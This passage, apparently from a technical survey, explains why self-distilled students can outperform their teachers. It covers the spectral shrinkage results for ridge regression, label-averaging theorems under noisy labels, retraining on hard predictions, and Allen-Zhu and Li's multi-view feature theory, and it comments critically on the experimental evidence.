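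The striking Air Quality result probably isn't an example of the theorem, in which nearly all of the gain comes from removing label noise. With only eight features and thousands of examples, label noise should have little effect on the coefficients. Dang and colleagues, who used the same eight features, note that the data change over time and treat the test set as coming from a different distribution. The best two-round weights, −0.9 and −16.2, may therefore have corrected for that change. One round also helped much more in Dang and colleagues' experiment than in this one, possibly because they computed ξ* from the test data.

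### One round for each spike

The eigenvectors of the training data differ from those of the population, which matters when there are many features. Measuring error only at the training inputs ignores this difference. *Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators*, by Lecoiu, Mukherjee and Sur, studies error on new inputs, in the limit where the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion. The "spectral shrinkage estimators" in its title are the methods, mentioned earlier, that differ only in the function they apply to the eigenvalues.

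The simplest case is *isotropic* data, where the inputs vary equally in every direction. Lecoiu and colleagues proved that, for such data, tuned ridge regression is the best method in the family, so no amount of distillation can beat it.

They next added *spikes*, a few directions in which the inputs vary more than in the others. If there are s spikes of different strengths, and the signal lies partly along each spike and partly outside them, then self-distillation can achieve the lowest risk in the family with s rounds but not with fewer. With a single spike, for example, one round is enough, while ridge regression alone falls short however well it is tuned.

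The number of rounds matches the number of spikes because of the form of the best shrinkage curve. In high dimensions, each spike spreads across many eigenvectors of the training data. The amount in an eigenvector with eigenvalue d is proportional to 1/(x − d), where x depends on the strength of the spike. Accounting for these amounts makes the best curve a weighted sum of s + 1 ridge curves, each with its own penalty. The teacher supplies one penalty and each round adds another, so s rounds give the required s + 1.

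This exact result relies on a broad definition of self-distillation. Every round needs a different penalty, and s of the s + 1 penalties are negative. A negative penalty rewards large coefficients, and if it is strong enough, the training loss has no minimum. Lecoiu and colleagues therefore define the student by the ridge formula instead of by minimizing a loss. They also show that, for almost any pattern of variation in the inputs, using the same positive λ in every round can bring the risk as close as desired to the lowest that any continuous shrinkage curve can achieve, given enough rounds and no restrictions on the weights ξ.

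The possible gain is largest when features outnumber examples. Lecoiu and colleagues reported the largest reduction in excess risk, relative to tuned ridge regression, across a range of spike strengths. With one spike, it was 44.55% for ten features per example and 3.78% for 0.5. With two spikes, it was 29.53% for seven features per example and 12.31% for 0.6. These figures assume the best possible weights and penalties, which depend on the unknown signal and noise. They also gave a way to choose the weights from training data and proved that the resulting risk approaches the best possible as the dataset grows.

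### Is ridge regression a fair baseline?

In these results, the student can improve on the teacher in two ways. It can correct for the teacher's bad tuning, a problem that better tuning would also fix. It can also apply a shrinkage curve that no single λ can produce, which can beat even the best-tuned ridge regression. Lu, Goodhill and Hu (2026) explain in *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation* that ridge falls short because the best curve can rise and fall, and can exceed 1.

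Lu and colleagues obtain such a curve without a teacher. They fit a polynomial shrinkage function directly, choosing its coefficients to minimize the error on each training example when that example is left out. Under suitable conditions, the risk of their method also approaches the best possible. Lecoiu and colleagues themselves list as an open question why anyone should prefer self-distillation to fitting the function directly.

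Another old method, *principal component regression*, keeps the whole signal along eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold and discards the rest. In the example with eigenvalues of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, keeping only the direction with eigenvalue 1 gives an excess risk of 1.00, compared with 0.99 for three rounds of distillation and 2.89 for ridge. So most of the gain from distillation in that example is due to ridge regression being poorly suited to the problem.

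Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved a more general result in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*. It covers every method whose shrinkage factor stays between 0 and 1 and never falls as the eigenvalue rises. On linear problems with a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, well-tuned principal component regression has at most a constant multiple of the excess risk of any such method. On some problems, its excess risk is lower than ridge regression's by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of examples.

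Self-distillation with a positive λ and ξ between 0 and 1 always produces a shrinkage factor of this kind, so the bound applies to it too. Lecoiu and colleagues' best student has a strictly lower risk than principal component regression when the data have spikes. This does not contradict the bound, because the bound allows for a constant factor and their student can use weights and penalties outside the usual ranges.

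Practitioners training neural networks normally keep ξ between 0 and 1. Within that range, self-distillation can still help an under-regularized ridge teacher. But the largest gains over tuned ridge regression, including the 47% on Air Quality, came from settings that practitioners rarely try, so they are poor evidence about why ordinary self-distillation improves networks.

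## Calculations with noisy labels: how the student corrects the teacher's errors

In the regression examples so far, label noise was a random error on every label. In classification, most labels are right and some are wrong. According to the denoising explanation, students outperform their teachers because the teachers' predictions are cleaner targets than the original labels.

### Ten photographs with three wrong labels

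Suppose a training set contains ten nearly identical photographs of cats, seven labeled "cat" and three labeled "dog", and ten photographs of dogs with the same proportion of errors. The photographs differ in small details, so a model can partly fit each label separately. Count a "cat" label as 1 and a "dog" label as 0, and assume that the teacher's predicted probability of "cat" for each cat photograph is a weighted average of the photograph's own label (40%), the average label of the ten cat photographs, which is 0.7 (40%), and a neutral value of 0.5 (20%).

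A correctly labelled photograph then gets 0.4 + 0.28 + 0.1 = 0.78, and a mislabelled one gets 0 + 0.28 + 0.1 = 0.38. In pure distillation, the student applies the same weights to these predictions, which average 0.66:

| Cat probability | Seven correctly labelled photographs | Three mislabelled photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | 1 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Student after one round | 0.68 | 0.52 |

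The teacher still classifies the three mislabelled photographs as dogs, but its predictions are closer to the truth than the labels were, with a mean squared error of 0.15 instead of 0.30. Trained on these predictions, the student classifies all ten photographs correctly, although it is less confident than the teacher about the seven that were labelled correctly.

If the teacher had memorized the labels, it would predict only 1s and 0s, and the student would repeat all three errors. If the teacher gave no weight to individual labels, it would classify all ten photographs correctly, so the student would have nothing to correct. The student therefore corrects its teacher only if the teacher has partly fitted the wrong labels.

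### Self-distillation as label averaging

The weights in this example follow a formula that Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, derived for a classifier with fixed features and K classes. They assumed that any two examples of the same class have similarity c, and any two examples of different classes have a lower similarity d. They also replaced the softmax function with a linear approximation. After m fits, counting the teacher's, the prediction for a training example is

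a^m · (its own label) + (b^m − a^m) · (the average label in its true class) + (1 − b^m) · (equal probabilities for all classes)

where a is smaller than b and both lie between 0 and 1. The example has a = 0.4 and b = 0.8.

Both a and b are shrinkage factors like those in kernel regression. With n examples per class and a ridge penalty λ, the effective penalty is K²nλ. The factor a applies to patterns that distinguish individual examples, which have an eigenvalue of 1 − c. The factor b applies to patterns that distinguish classes, which have the larger eigenvalue 1 − c + n(c − d) because all n examples of a class contribute to them. Label averaging in this model is therefore a form of uneven regularization. Random label errors lie mostly along the patterns with the smaller eigenvalue, which shrink fastest.

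Jeong and Chung proved that every training example ends up in its true class if, within each class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of any one wrong label by more than

1 / ((b/a)^m − 1)

In the example, the difference between the shares is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The teacher would need a difference of more than 1, which is impossible, while the student needs only 0.33 after one round and 0.14 after two. With more rounds, the student can tolerate more noise, but every prediction becomes less confident. After nine rounds, the cat probability is about 0.52 for all ten photographs. The correct class still ranks first, so if accuracy falls after many rounds, the cause must lie outside the formula, such as chance variation in a finite dataset.

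Jeong and Chung also proposed a variant for very noisy labels, based on *partial label learning*, in which each example comes with a set of candidate classes. The student's target gives a probability of ½ to each of the teacher's two most likely classes. These are usually the true class and either the wrong label, if the example is mislabelled, or the most common wrong label, if it is not. The true class is then in every target, while the other candidate varies. In theory, one round of this method classifies every training example correctly whenever the correct label is the most common one in each class, however small its lead. This requires the wrong labels to vary. In the ten-photograph example, every target would be half cat and half dog, so the student could not learn which was correct.

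Jeong and Chung tested both methods on CIFAR-100 by *linear probing*, which means training only a final layer on top of a frozen, pretrained network. They replaced most of the labels with random wrong ones and measured test accuracy:

| Model | 70% wrong labels | 80% wrong labels | 85% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 51.2% | 42.7% | 35.3% |
| Student after one round | 52.9% | 44.8% | 38.3% |
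| Student after three rounds | 52.7% | 45.3% | 38.4% |
| Partial-label student | 52.0% | 47.5% | 42.2% |

The published version, *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2025), notes that these gains cannot come from learning new features, because the features are fixed. However, the experiments are a favourable test, because Jeong and Chung chose λ to make b/a close to 2 so that the effect of distillation would be visible. A teacher with a better λ might have left less to gain. Their assumption about similarity is also only roughly true of CIFAR-100. The average similarity was 0.54 within a class and 0.45 between classes, with standard deviations of about 0.12 and 0.11, so many pairs from different classes are more alike than many pairs from the same class.

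### A theorem for logistic regression

Das and Sanghavi had earlier proved a similar result for two classes and one round of pure distillation. They analysed logistic regression with cross-entropy loss and a ridge penalty, and assumed that examples of different classes have zero similarity. Their proof also approximates the softmax (here a sigmoid) by a straight line, but it bounds the resulting error.

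When few labels are wrong, the teacher classifies everything correctly. When close to half are wrong, teacher and student both reproduce the wrong labels. In between, the teacher reproduces them but the student corrects them all. For one choice of penalty, the theorem guarantees that the student does so when between 37.5% and 46.1% of the labels are wrong. With 40% wrong labels, the teacher's accuracy is 60% and the student's is 100%. Das and Sanghavi's numerical solutions showed that the actual range is wider. They also proved that, within a class, the student's predictions vary less than the teacher's. In the ten-photograph example, the gap between the predictions for correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs falls from 0.40 to 0.16.

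Both this theorem and Jeong and Chung's treat the training set as if it were the whole population. This matters because a new photograph has no label of its own to distort the prediction. If a new cat photograph is as similar to the original ten as they are to each other, the teacher gives it a cat probability of 0.63 and the student gives it 0.61, so both classify it correctly. The theorems therefore explain how a student recovers the true labels of its training examples, but they are weaker evidence about accuracy on new data.

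### Why the best mixing weight can exceed 1

The teacher's prediction for each of the ten photographs still contains 40% of that photograph's own label. A mixing weight ξ above 1 can remove this contribution. At ξ = 5/3, the student's target is 5/3 of the teacher's prediction minus 2/3 of the original label. For a correctly labelled photograph, the target is 1.30 − 0.67 = 0.63, and for a mislabelled one it is 0.63 − 0 = 0.63. The targets no longer depend on which photographs had the wrong label, and they equal the teacher's prediction for a new photograph.

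Removing an example's own label is worthwhile only if the label is unreliable. Das and Sanghavi showed this for ridge regression, where raising ξ reduces variance but adds bias. Along an eigenvector with shrinkage factor s, the student keeps the fraction s(1 − ξ(1 − s)) of the label signal. Suppose that s = 0.5 and the true signal has strength 1:

| Variance of the label noise | Best fraction to keep | Best ξ |
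|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

Pure distillation cannot reduce the fraction below 0.25, which is still too high when the labels are very noisy. Das and Sanghavi proved that the best ξ always rises with the noise variance. As the noise grows without limit, the best ξ approaches a value above 1, which is 2 in this example. They call using a weight above 1 "anti-learning" the given labels.

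Classification experiments tested this using linear probing with half of the training labels wrong. The best weight, ξ, was above 1 in all six main comparisons, though the benefit varied. On Caltech-256, a collection of images in 257 classes, with random label errors and ResNet-34 features, the student's lead over the teacher was 5.2 percentage points at ξ = 0.5, 8.5 at ξ = 1 and 10.0 at ξ = 1.5. With VGG-16 features, the lead grew from 2.0 points at ξ = 1 to 5.9 at ξ = 3.5. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, with ResNet-34 features and errors concentrated on easily confused classes, raising the weight above 1 made almost no difference.

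A separate experiment varied the noise and kept ξ at 1. These are the student's gains over its teacher in percentage points, with random errors and ResNet-34 features:

| Wrong labels added | Caltech-256 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.04 | −0.23 | −0.37 |
| 10% | 2.51 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 6.14 | 1.34 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 8.54 | 2.11 | 1.12 |

The denoising explanation predicts this steady rise. However, Das and Sanghavi used the same penalty at every noise level, and noisier labels need a larger one, so some of the rise may come from the student compensating for a teacher with too little regularization. For ridge regression, they found conditions under which the best student beats even the best-tuned teacher. The main condition is that the signal is strongest along the directions with the largest eigenvalues. They also proved that on some problems no student beats that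 teacher at any noise level.

### Separating denoising from dark knowledge

A teacher's soft labels could help the student by correcting wrong labels or by conveying dark knowledge. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) separated the two effects in a model simple enough that they could calculate the error on new data. A linear classifier has to tell apart two overlapping clouds of inputs, one for each class, and a fixed fraction of the training labels is wrong. Takanami and colleagues chose the settings that minimize error for both teacher and student, so the student had to beat a well-tuned teacher.

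Takanami and colleagues first set the label noise to zero. With no wrong labels to correct, any gain had to come from the soft labels, and it stayed below 0.4% for every dataset size and degree of overlap they tried. They then added label noise and compared students trained on soft labels with students trained on the teacher's hard labels, which contain no dark knowledge. With plenty of noise and data, hard labels gave nearly the whole gain. Soft labels had a clear advantage only where the total gain was small. They concluded that denoising is the main cause of improvement in this model.

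Their result is for problems with two classes, so it provides little evidence about dark knowledge in problems with many classes. With only one wrong class, a soft label can convey the teacher's confidence but not which wrong classes resemble the right one.

The gain from self-distillation also depends on the size of the dataset. Takanami and colleagues studied an example in which 40% of the labels were wrong, tuning every round for the lowest error. With at least ten training examples per input dimension, three rounds brought the error close to that of a model trained on correct labels, but the teacher was already good, so there was little to gain. With fewer than about 0.2 examples per dimension, the teacher was too poor to correct many labels, and even ten rounds barely helped. The gain was largest in between, where the teacher could correct labels but was still far from the best possible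 classifier.

Too many rounds of distillation can undo the gain. When the penalty is extremely large in every round and there is too little data for the amount of overlap, the student's accuracy eventually falls to chance. The part of the student's weights that points in the right direction peaks after a few rounds, while the random part keeps growing. When one class is more common than the other, repeated distillation can also push the decision boundary too far to one side. Takanami and colleagues found that fixing the classifier's offset at the teacher's value largely prevents this.

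Their calculations use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not mathematically rigorous, but the results agreed with simulations. They also trained a linear classifier to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, using features from a pretrained ResNet-18 and making 40% of the labels wrong. Distillation improved performance by about 5% at intermediate dataset sizes and hardly at all at the largest. Hard labels again accounted for a significant part of the gain. They could not test the predicted decline for very small datasets because it would have required too few images.

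### Retraining on hard predictions

If denoising is the main benefit, training on only the teacher's most likely class for each example should work too. This would explain why Mobahi and colleagues' students improved even without soft labels. In *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2024) proved that such training can improve a simple linear classifier's accuracy on new data. Their theorem requires two classes with a gap between them and a fraction p of wrong labels close to one half. With d features, it also requires at least roughly d/(1 − 2p)² training examples, ignoring a logarithmic factor, because with fewer examples the teacher's predictions are no more accurate than the given labels. The proof also needs an upper limit of roughly d²/(1 − 2p)² examples, which may not be necessary in practice.

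The gap between the classes matters because a teacher can correct a wrong label most easily when the example is far from the boundary between them. In an illustration with widely separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With a smaller gap but the same noise and number of examples, retraining did not improve accuracy.

Das and colleagues also tried *consensus-based retraining*, which keeps only the examples on which the teacher's prediction matches the given label. They applied it to label differential privacy, which protects people's data by deliberately randomizing labels. On CIFAR-10 with strong privacy protection, 33% of the given labels were correct, compared with 59% of the teacher's predictions. The teacher's predictions matched the given labels on about 31% of the training examples, and 76% of those matching labels were correct. Test accuracy was 57.8%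 for the teacher, 60.1% after retraining on all of its predictions, and 63.8% after retraining on the consensus examples.

One of their results does not fit the simplest version of the denoising explanation. On CIFAR-100 with weaker privacy protection, the teacher's predictions were slightly less accurate than the given labels (66.5% versus 68.1%), yet retraining on all the predictions still raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 57.0%. The student's targets contained more errors than the teacher's, so target accuracy alone cannot explain the gain. The errors in the predictions may have done less harm because they were less random.

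The teacher's predictions and the given labels both carry information, which raises the question of how to combine them. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derived the best combination for two overlapping clouds with labels of +1 and −1. The best target is the probability that the true label is +1 minus the probability that it is −1. The log-odds of +1 are a sum of three terms:

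(a multiple of the model's prediction) + (given label) · log((1 − p)/p) + log(π₊/π₋)

where π₊ and π₋ are the proportions of the two classes. A given label of +1 adds 2.2 to the log-odds when 10% of labels are wrong, 0.4 when 40% are wrong and nothing when half are wrong.

The given label always has a positive weight here if fewer than half the labels are wrong. This is consistent with the case for ξ above 1, where the weight is negative, because Javanmard and colleagues' algorithm first subtracts each example's own contribution from its prediction. In ordinary self-distillation, the prediction still includes that contribution, and a negative weight on the given label is a way of removing it.

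### Shared errors and clean data

Averaging helps only when wrong labels are a minority among similar examples. If seven of the ten cat photographs had the label "dog", the teacher would still classify the three correctly labelled ones as cats, with a probability of 0.62. The student would lower this probability to 0.48 and misclassify all ten. Averaging also removes labels that are rare but correct. For example, a single wolf among nine similar-looking huskies would be labelled a husky. A much smaller teacher can also introduce errors that similar examples share.

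Jeong and Chung tested a case of this kind on CIFAR-10 by making one wrong class twice as likely as each of the others. With 85% of the labels wrong, 15% of the examples in each class had the correct label and 17% had the most common wrong one. One round of distillation lowered test accuracy from 24.4% to 22.0%. Distillation can still help when similar classes are confused with each other. When Das and Sanghavi made half of the CIFAR-100 labels wrong by swapping them among related classes, the student gained 4.2 points, twice as much as with random errors. Each wrong class had only about an eighth of the labels, so the correct label was still by far the most common.

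Denoising alone does not explain gains on nearly clean data. Without added label noise, Das and Sanghavi's students were slightly worse than their teachers, but Pham and colleagues' student outperformed a strong CIFAR-10 teacher. Undetected errors in standard datasets might account for some of that improvement, but even with 10% of labels corrupted, Das and Sanghavi's students gained only 0.63 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.10 on Food-101. Das and Sanghavi trained only a final layer, whereas Pham and colleagues trained whole networks, in which the student can also learn features that differ from its teacher's.

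## The multi-view theorem for trained neural networks

Unlike a kernel model or a linear probe, a student trained as a whole network can learn a feature that its teacher missed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) built a theory on this difference in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. The difference would also explain why self-distillation generally failed to improve kernel models in their experiments. In the theory, every label is correct and every network reaches 100% training accuracy, so the student has no label noise to average away. It improves on its teacher because two networks with the same architecture and data learn different features by chance.

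### Images with two features

A photograph of a car usually shows wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of these is enough to identify it. In a photograph taken from the front, the wheels may be missing. Allen-Zhu and Li call data of this kind *multi-view*. Their simplest example has two classes and four features: v₁ and v₂ each identify class 1, and v₃ and v₄ each identify class 2. The images of class 1 come in three kinds:

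- 80% contain both v₁ and v₂ at full strength.
- 10% contain only v₁.
- 10% contain only v₂.

Every image of class 1 also contains v₃ or v₄ at a tenth of full strength, much as a car's headlights may look a little like a cat's eyes. Class 2 has the same structure with the two pairs of features swapped. Images with both of their class's features are *multi-view* data, and the 20% with only one are *single-view* data.

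A network trained on hard labels starts with random weights, which happen to respond slightly more to one feature of each class than to the other. Suppose the features with the stronger response are v₁ and v₃. The network quickly learns both and then classifies 90% of the training images correctly. The gradient from an image is proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong classes, so these images almost stop affecting the weights. The other 10%, which contain only v₂ or only v₄, are too few for the network to learn a new feature from them. It memorizes them by their random noise instead.

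Training accuracy is now 100%, but new images have different noise, so the network fails on the 10% of test images that lack the features it learned. With only two classes, it would classify some of these correctly by chance. The theorems cover the case of many classes, where a random guess is almost always wrong.

The random start matters so much because of the activation function. The networks in the theory use a smoothed form of ReLU, which blocks negative inputs and passes positive ones. The smoothed form raises small inputs to a power, the fourth in the main version, so early in training the weight on each feature grows at a rate roughly proportional to its cube. If the weight on v₁ starts 10% larger than the weight on v₂, it grows a hundredfold while the weight on v₂ grows 2.4-fold, and by then the gradient has nearly vanished.

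### How a soft label teaches a missing feature

An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks trained from different random starts. With enough networks, it has learned all four features. If an image of class 1 contains v₁, v₂ and a trace of v₃, the ensemble's scores for the two classes are in the ratio 2 to 0.1, where the 2 comes from v₁ and v₂ and the 0.1 comes from v₃.

A network that has learned v₄ but not v₃ gives this image scores of (2, 0) on the same scale. These scores are ideal under the hard label, so nothing pushes the network to learn v₃. Under the soft label, however, the class 2 score is 0.1 too low. Apart from noise, v₃ is the only thing in the image that points to class 2, so the network has to learn v₃ to match the target. It therefore learns a feature of class 2 from images of class 1, and it then correctly classifies images of class 2 that contain only v₃.

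Hinton and colleagues described dark knowledge as the resemblance between classes. In the multi-view account it is more specific, because the small score shows which features this image contains.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network that has learned one feature of each class. If the teacher learned v₃ for class 2 and the student learned v₄, the teacher's soft labels include traces of v₃, so the student ends up with both features. If both networks learned v₃, the soft labels contain nothing new about class 2. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore describe self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of two networks, distilled into one.

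### Counting the errors

A single network misses any given feature with probability ½. A self-distilled student misses it only if the teacher missed it too, which has probability ¼. With ten networks, the probability that all of them missed it is 1/1,024. Multiplying these by the share of single-view images gives the test error. Allen-Zhu and Li proved matching results for a large number of classes, k, where μ is the share of single-view data:

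| Model | Chance of missing a given feature | Error if 20% of images are single-view | Proven error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1/2 | 10% | 0.49μ to 0.51μ |
| Self-distilled student | 1/4 | 5% | At most 0.26μ |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 1/1,024 | 0.02% | At most 0.001μ |
| Student of the ensemble | 1/1,024 | 0.02% | At most 0.001μ |

The theorem for ensembles requires a number of networks that grows as a power of log k, rather than specifically ten. All the theorems hold with probability close to 1, and all the models fit the training set perfectly.

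In the two-class example, the student's 5% error is an average. Its actual error is 0%, 5% or 10%, depending on whether it and the teacher learned different features for both classes, one class or neither. With many classes these differences average out, which is why the theorem can bound a single network's error so tightly. This averaging also explains why networks that have learned different features are about equally accurate. On CIFAR-100, Allen-Zhu and Li found that accuracy varied between random starts with a standard deviation of only about 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

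Halving the error requires both features of a class to be about equally easy to learn, and the self-distillation theorem adds an assumption to ensure this. Suppose nine in ten networks learned v₁, while the single-view images were still split evenly between v₁ and v₂. A single network would still have an error of 0.5μ, but the self-distilled student's error would be 0.41μ, because it and its teacher would usually miss the same feature. By the same calculation, a second round should bring another large gain, but Allen-Zhu and Li found that repeated rounds added very little.

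### What the theorems assume

In the full model, an image consists of k² patches. Each class has two features, and all the features are orthogonal. The features of an image's own class appear in a few patches with a total weight of at least 1. Features of other classes appear occasionally, with a total weight of at most 0.4 in multi-view images. The other patches contain only noise. The noise in each patch is weak, but for a linear classifier it can add up to about √k, much more than the signal.

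The network has two layers. It compares every patch with a set of learned filters, applies the smoothed ReLU and adds up the results. The smoothing removes most of the weak noise, shrinking an input at a tenth of the threshold by a factor of 4,000.

Single-view images must also be rare. In the main version, the training set contains about k^1.2 of them, or k^0.2 per class, which is about four when there are 1,000 classes. With many more, the network might learn the second feature from hard labels, and the teacher would then add nothing. The theorems also hold only when k is sufficiently large, and the required k may be very large. In the main version, a single-view image still contains its weaker feature at a strength of k^−0.01, which falls to 0.1 only when k reaches 10^100. The appendix allows a wider range of settings, but the theorems are still better evidence for a mechanism than for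 the size of its effect.

The student in the self-distillation theorem has already learned its own features before distillation begins, whereas an ordinary student starts from fresh weights. In the theorem, two networks first train separately on the labels, and one of them then continues training on the other's outputs. This difference may matter little in practice, because Allen-Zhu and Li tried the three-stage procedure on real networks and got almost the same accuracy as with the usual two stages.

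The other difference is in the update rule. In the theorem, distillation raises the student's score for a class if the softened score is below the teacher's but never lowers it if it is above, so the student can add the teacher's features without losing its own. An ordinary distillation loss also lowers scores that are above the teacher's, so it penalizes a student for responding to a trace that the teacher missed. In pure distillation, a student that matched its teacher perfectly would keep only the teacher's features. The theory therefore fits best when the student also trains on the original labels or doesn't match the teacher exactly.

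### Ensembles of distilled students

Allen-Zhu and Li tested six image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are some of their accuracies on CIFAR-100, where in a name such as ResNet-28-2 the first number is the number of layers and the second is the width relative to the standard design:

| Model | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-2 | ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 71.7% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
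| Self-distilled student | 73.1% | 78.1% | 83.6% |
| Student of a ten-network ensemble | 73.6% | 78.9% | 83.8% |
| Ten-network ensemble | 76.9% | 81.1% | 84.7% |
| Ensemble of ten such students | 75.6% | 80.4% | 84.9% |

Across the six networks, averaging ten students of the ensemble raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 percentage points, while averaging ten networks trained on labels raised it by 3.2 to 5.2. Distilled students are therefore more alike than ordinary networks, as the theory predicts, but they still differ enough for averaging to help. Averaging would add nothing if every student had learned all the ensemble's features, and Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that each has learned most of them.

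Size alone does not explain why ensembles do better. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained the sum of ten ResNet-28-2 networks as one model, its accuracy was 73.2%, below that of a single network. This fits the theory, because in joint training the gradient vanishes for all ten networks as soon as their sum classifies the images correctly.

The sizes of the gains fit the theory less well. It predicts that a student of one network should gain half as much as a student of an ensemble, but on CIFAR-100 it gained 68% to 92% as much. The ensemble's student should also match the ensemble, but it achieved only 37% to 79% of the ensemble's gain. Since one teacher helped nearly as much as an ensemble of ten, perhaps part of the benefit comes from training on soft labels of any kind, regardless of how many features the teacher learned.

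### Removing channels

To look for multi-view structure in real images, Allen-Zhu and Li cut a trained network in two. They froze the lower layers and used their output, which consists of many *channels*, as the input for new networks. Some of the new networks received every channel, and others received only a fraction of the channels or averages over groups of them. With ResNet-28-2 cut after the second of its three blocks, the accuracies on CIFAR-100 were:

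| Input to each new network | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 channels | 76.1% | 79.6% |
| A different eighth of the channels | 69.2% | 78.2% |
| Averages over groups of eight channels | 68.9% | 72.9% |

The last two rows are the most informative. Individual networks were about as inaccurate with an eighth of the channels as with averages. But the ensemble recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy when each network had different channels, which means that the networks made different mistakes. It recovered much less when all eight had averages. These results are what one would expect if separate groups of channels contain different features, each sufficient to classify most images.

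Allen-Zhu and Li also point out that many single networks barely needed the missing channels. With ResNet-28-10 cut after the first block, reducing the input from 160 channels to 20 lowered accuracy only from 81.2% to 80.1%. This is weaker evidence because the first block keeps the image's full resolution, so 20 channels contain almost seven times as many numbers as the original three-channel image. A network could do well with them because they still describe the whole image, not because one feature is enough.

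### Data without separate features

If ensembles help because the data have multi-view structure, they should not help on data without it. Allen-Zhu and Li generated inputs from Gaussians or Gaussian mixtures and used small hidden networks to assign them to ten classes. They varied the type of hidden network, added label noise to some datasets, and trained ten networks of each of several designs on every dataset. In their summary of the results, no ensemble beat the best single network by more than 0.9 percentage points, and most did slightly worse.

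This comparison makes the ensembles' gains look smaller because it measures them against the best of ten networks, whereas the comparison on real images used the average network. On one dataset with 10% label noise, a four-layer residual network averaged 70.3%, the best of ten reached 71.8%, and the ensemble reached 72.6%. Allen-Zhu and Li report this as a gain of 0.8 points, but the gain over the average network is 2.3 points. Ensembles of networks therefore also improve accuracy on Gaussian-like data, though generally by less than the 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-100.

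The experiment also tested only ensembles, not self-distillation. Takanami and colleagues calculated that students can clearly outperform their teachers on Gaussian data when many labels are wrong. So even if the multi-view theory is right about clean labels, self-distillation does not always need multi-view structure to improve on the teacher.

### Codistillation with separate views

In *codistillation*, several networks train at the same time, and each one's loss includes a penalty for differing from the others' predictions. Sodhani, Delalleau and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Codistillation for Distributed Training*, used it to test the multi-view theory. They took a ResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10, kept its first block and reset all the later layers. They then divided the block's 160 output channels into eight groups of 20 and gave each new network one group. They compared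 two, four and eight networks under three conditions:

| First block | Channels | Effect of adding networks |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and frozen | Different for each network | Accuracy kept rising up to eight |
| Pretrained, but free to change | Different for each network at the start | Accuracy rose up to four, then hardly changed |
| Trained from random weights | The same group for every network | Accuracy rose up to four, then fell |

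The benefit of adding networks lasted longest when each was forced to use different features throughout training. Sodhani and colleagues conclude that providing different views only at the start is probably not enough.

However, the frozen condition differs from the theorem's setting, where the student has access to both features but has failed to learn one. In the frozen condition, a network has no access to the other networks' channels, so it can only use whatever related information its own channels contain. The experiment shows that varied teachers are useful, but not that a student adopts its teacher's features.

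Results on ordinary tasks were mixed. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, four ResNet-50 networks did no better than two. On a small German-to-English translation dataset, BLEU scores, which measure translation quality, rose from 33.1 for one network to 33.9 for eight. Sodhani and colleagues also found that codistillation acts as a regularizer. It kept the weights closer to their starting values, and the researchers had to reduce other regularization during training to avoid underfitting. Some of the benefit on small datasets may therefore come from reduced overfitting.

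### Learning the missing feature without a teacher

Later theorems confirm that ordinary training can leave a feature unlearned, and they identify other remedies. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies a slightly simpler version of the data with the same kind of network. It proves that training on hard labels teaches the network exactly one feature for nearly every class, and that this holds for any training time polynomial in the number of classes. The theory thus predicts a lasting advantage for the student, whereas in Xie and colleagues' account a model trained on labels eventually catches up.

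Midpoint Mixup trains the network on the average of two images, with a target of ½ for each image's class. Suppose an image contains feature v₁ with weight β and feature v₂ with weight 1 − β, where β varies between 0.1 and 0.9. A network that has learned only v₁ gives the class a score proportional to β, so one image in a pair often scores higher than the other. The target requires equal scores for every pair. A network that counts both features equally meets this requirement, since β + (1 − β) is always 1. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that a network trained this way learns both features of every class.

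Their theorems concern features, not accuracy, because every image in their data contains both features and a network needs only one for a perfect score. To test this on real images, they attached a second image from a fixed other class to each training image, then blanked out the attached image at test time so that a network relying on it would fail. On CIFAR-100, the test error was 69.3% with ordinary training and 53.6% with Midpoint Mixup. Standard Mixup, which averages images in random proportions, did equally well on CIFAR-100 and better on two other datasets, although the proof does not cover it.

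A network can also act as its own teacher. FixMatch, a method for learning from unlabelled images, takes a network's confident prediction for an image and uses it as a hard label for a heavily altered copy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed the method on multi-view data in *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning*. If the alteration removes the feature the network has learned, the network has to classify the copy using the other feature. Li and colleagues proved that, given far more unlabelled images than labelled ones, FixMatch learns every feature and makes almost no test errors, whereas training only on the labelled images leads to errors on up to half of the single-view data. Their result also shows that hard labels, like soft ones, can teach a missing feature if something hides the feature the network already knows.

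If these results carry over to real networks, self-distillation should help less when training already includes strong data augmentation. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks were trained with cutout, which hides part of each image, and still gained 1.5 to 2.2 points from self-distillation on CIFAR-100. Either cutout left some features unlearned or the gain came from something else.

### Measuring features in trained networks

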